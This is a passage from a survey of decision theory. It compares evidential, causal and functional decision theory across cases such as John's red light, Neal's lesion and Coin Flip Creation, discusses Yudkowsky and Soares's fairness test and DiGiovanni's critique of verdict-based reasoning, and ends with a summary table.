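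*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) also uses a new case to question this defence of EDT. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him through two rounds. In each round he sees a light, which has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. They erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he would always make the same decision on seeing red. He now sees a red light.

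If John doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture is 90%. If he pays, he must be in one of two sequences. After two reds the chance of torture is 90%, because the second red gives him no new information. After a green and a red it is 50%. So his credence in torture if he pays is below 90%, and EDT recommends paying if he cares enough about avoiding torture. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar, since neither his act nor his decision procedure affects the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that EDT recommends paying for better news, and that one can object to this without objecting to one-boxing, which FDT also recommends.

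Counting prisoners instead of sightings of a red light shows the mistake. Given the probabilities above, the captors torture about 84% of the prisoners who see red at least once, whether the prisoners' policy is to pay or to refuse. But torture follows 90% of sightings by refusers and only about 87% of sightings by payers. Paying creates extra red lights, half of them for prisoners who will go free, which lowers the percentage without saving anyone from torture. Payers are just as likely to be tortured and have less money, so here EDT can't even appeal to the average payoff of people who take its advice.

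Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that John's credences are controversial because of the memory loss. Some philosophers hold that on seeing red he should conclude only that he sees red at least once. Paying would then not lower his credence in torture, and EDT would agree with the other theories.

### Fair problems

Any decision theory will do badly if someone sets out to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which chooses whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would prosper if a predictor gave money only to them, but this would not show that the theory is good. Causal theorists say that Newcomb's problem is rigged against them in the same way.

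Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Payoffs may depend on a prediction of her act, but not on how she decides or on what she would do in some other problem. Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will take one box, whatever their reasons. A problem in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or for being disposed to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival theory.

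Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet state the test precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent always suffers it, while agents who follow other theories may escape. Intuitively, one should compare the FDT agent with a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of a CDT agent does. But they have no general method for finding the matching problem.

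Read literally, the test excludes the Smoking Lesion, because cancer there depends on the lesion and not on anything the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares use that case against EDT, so they presumably mean to allow chance events that are equally likely under every theory. The test then also allows the cosmic ray, the soda, the standard versions of the Murder Lesion, and Demski's robots, since the hunter destroys the same proportion of robots whichever theory they follow.

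Neal's lesion is harder to classify. It is more common among CDT's followers, but not because they follow CDT. If fairness only requires that a theory not *cause* its followers' bad luck, the case is fair and the smokers do better. The case is unfair if luck must also be uncorrelated with theory, and then the smokers' higher death rate isn't evidence about CDT. The death rate doesn't count against smoking on either reading, but choosing between the readings is nearly the same as choosing between the installation average and the follower average, so the fairness test can't justify using one average over the other.

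Whether the two-boxing gene problem is fair depends on why Omega looks at the gene. If Omega wants to penalise a way of thinking, it is like the mind reader. If Omega uses the gene because carriers take both boxes, it is closer to Newcomb's predictor, and FDT takes one box in that version.

Coin Flip Creation fails the test if Omega overrides its creations, because their theory then no longer determines what they do. But on Nesov's account, Omega decides which procedures to put in the rich world by working out what they will choose. That rewards predicted behaviour, which the test seems to permit. An FDT agent who took both boxes would then do worse than an EDT agent in a fair problem, unless Heighn is right that it isn't a proper decision problem at all.

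The bet on the past counts as fair even on the literal test, because Suzie's payoff depends only on which bet she takes. FDT does worse than EDT in this problem unless P depends on the output of her decision function, which FDT's defenders would have to show.

### Are verdicts evidence?

Since no measure is neutral, people often judge directly that one should smoke, or take one box, and count it against a theory if it disagrees. Kment says a new account is needed "to get all cases right". Treutlein uses Coin Flip Creation in the same way.

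DiGiovanni (2026) objects to this method in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He thinks that to judge that one should choose an act is to claim that there are decisive reasons for it, and that the strength of the judgement is not a further reason. He compares someone who relies on that strength to a gambler who finds it obvious that he should play an unfamiliar dice game and then adjusts his probabilities until playing has a positive expected value. On his view, cases can help us discover possible reasons, but we must then assess those reasons.

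He applies this to the Smoking Lesion, where he shares the common view that one should smoke. The reason seems to be that choosing well is not a matter of arranging to receive good news. But he also thinks one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma, because the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same. That looks like arranging good news too, unless the guarantee matters for some other reason. In FDT, it matters because the agent identifies with her algorithm. DiGiovanni doubts that he is an algorithm, and thinks he would need an independent argument for it, since adopting the idea to get the desired answer about the copy would be reasoning backwards.

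This is a serious objection to defending FDT by pointing to its record in a list of cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares say their primary argument is that FDT performs better in various dilemmas. The objection is less damaging to their account of how lesions differ from predictors, which offers a reason, though a disputed one.

*How to not do decision theory backwards* grants that a strong judgement about a case can be a sign of reasons we have not yet put into words, but asks why we should trust such signs, since we rarely find out whether they were right. It also rejects the usual compromise of adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other, because that still treats the judgements as direct support for the principles.

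The demand for a track record seems too strict for at least some verdicts. Even the causal theorists Ahmed has asked prefer Bet 2. They have no motive to say so, which makes it more likely that they have noticed something about the bet that CDT leaves out. This agreement is a reason to keep looking for a principle. The verdict on Coin Flip Creation carries much less weight, because people's answers largely match the theory they already hold.

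The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is any fact about which theory is better until someone says what "better" means. It compares the dispute to an argument over the best programming language. These cases don't support so strong a conclusion, because a theory can still be worse by every measure its own defenders would accept. EDT is worse in this way when John pays for his red light given the credences that Isaacs and Levinstein favour, though in most of the cases no theory is.

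### The cases compared

The table compares acts by all three averages. For the follower and installation averages, it lists the act recommended by the theory that does better. "Disputed" in an FDT entry means that logical decision theorists disagree or that FDT's recommendation depends on how one models the dependence.

| Case | What the hidden cause acts on | EDT / CDT / FDT | Act average favours | Follower average favours | Installation average favours |
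|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking Lesion | desire to smoke | refrain / smoke / smoke | refraining | smoking | smoking |
| Neal's lesion | choice of decision rule | refrain / smoke / smoke | refraining | refraining | smoking |
| Cosmic ray, for an agent who expects to take $1 | the act or the decision | $1 / $100 / $100 | $1 | $100 | $100 |
| Demski's smoke-loving robots | preferences | mostly refrain / smoke / smoke | neither, once EDT robots settle | smoking | smoking |
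| Treutlein's smoke-loving robots | preferences | smoke, if already in the habit / refrain / smoke, if they can identify their function | smoking | smoking | smoking |
| Newcomb's Soda | unconscious desire | chocolate / vanilla / vanilla | chocolate | vanilla | vanilla |
| Two-boxing gene | not specified | one box / two / one if Omega's rule depends on her procedure's output, otherwise two | one box | one box if the gene affects which theory people follow, otherwise two | one box if installation changes Omega's rule, otherwise two |
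| Coin Flip Creation | the theory or the act | one box / two / disputed | one box | one box, or neither if Omega overrides its creations | undefined |
| Murder Lesion | nerve and aim | refrain / either, on Joyce's account / depends on how the lesion works | refraining | refraining if shooting takes nerve, otherwise shooting | refraining if shooting takes nerve, otherwise shooting |
| John's red light | what he sees, not what he chooses | pay / refuse / refuse | refusing, if one counts people and not sightings | refusing | refusing |
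| Bet on the past | the act | Bet 2 / Bet 1 / disputed | Bet 2 | Bet 2 | Bet 1, if the past stays fixed |
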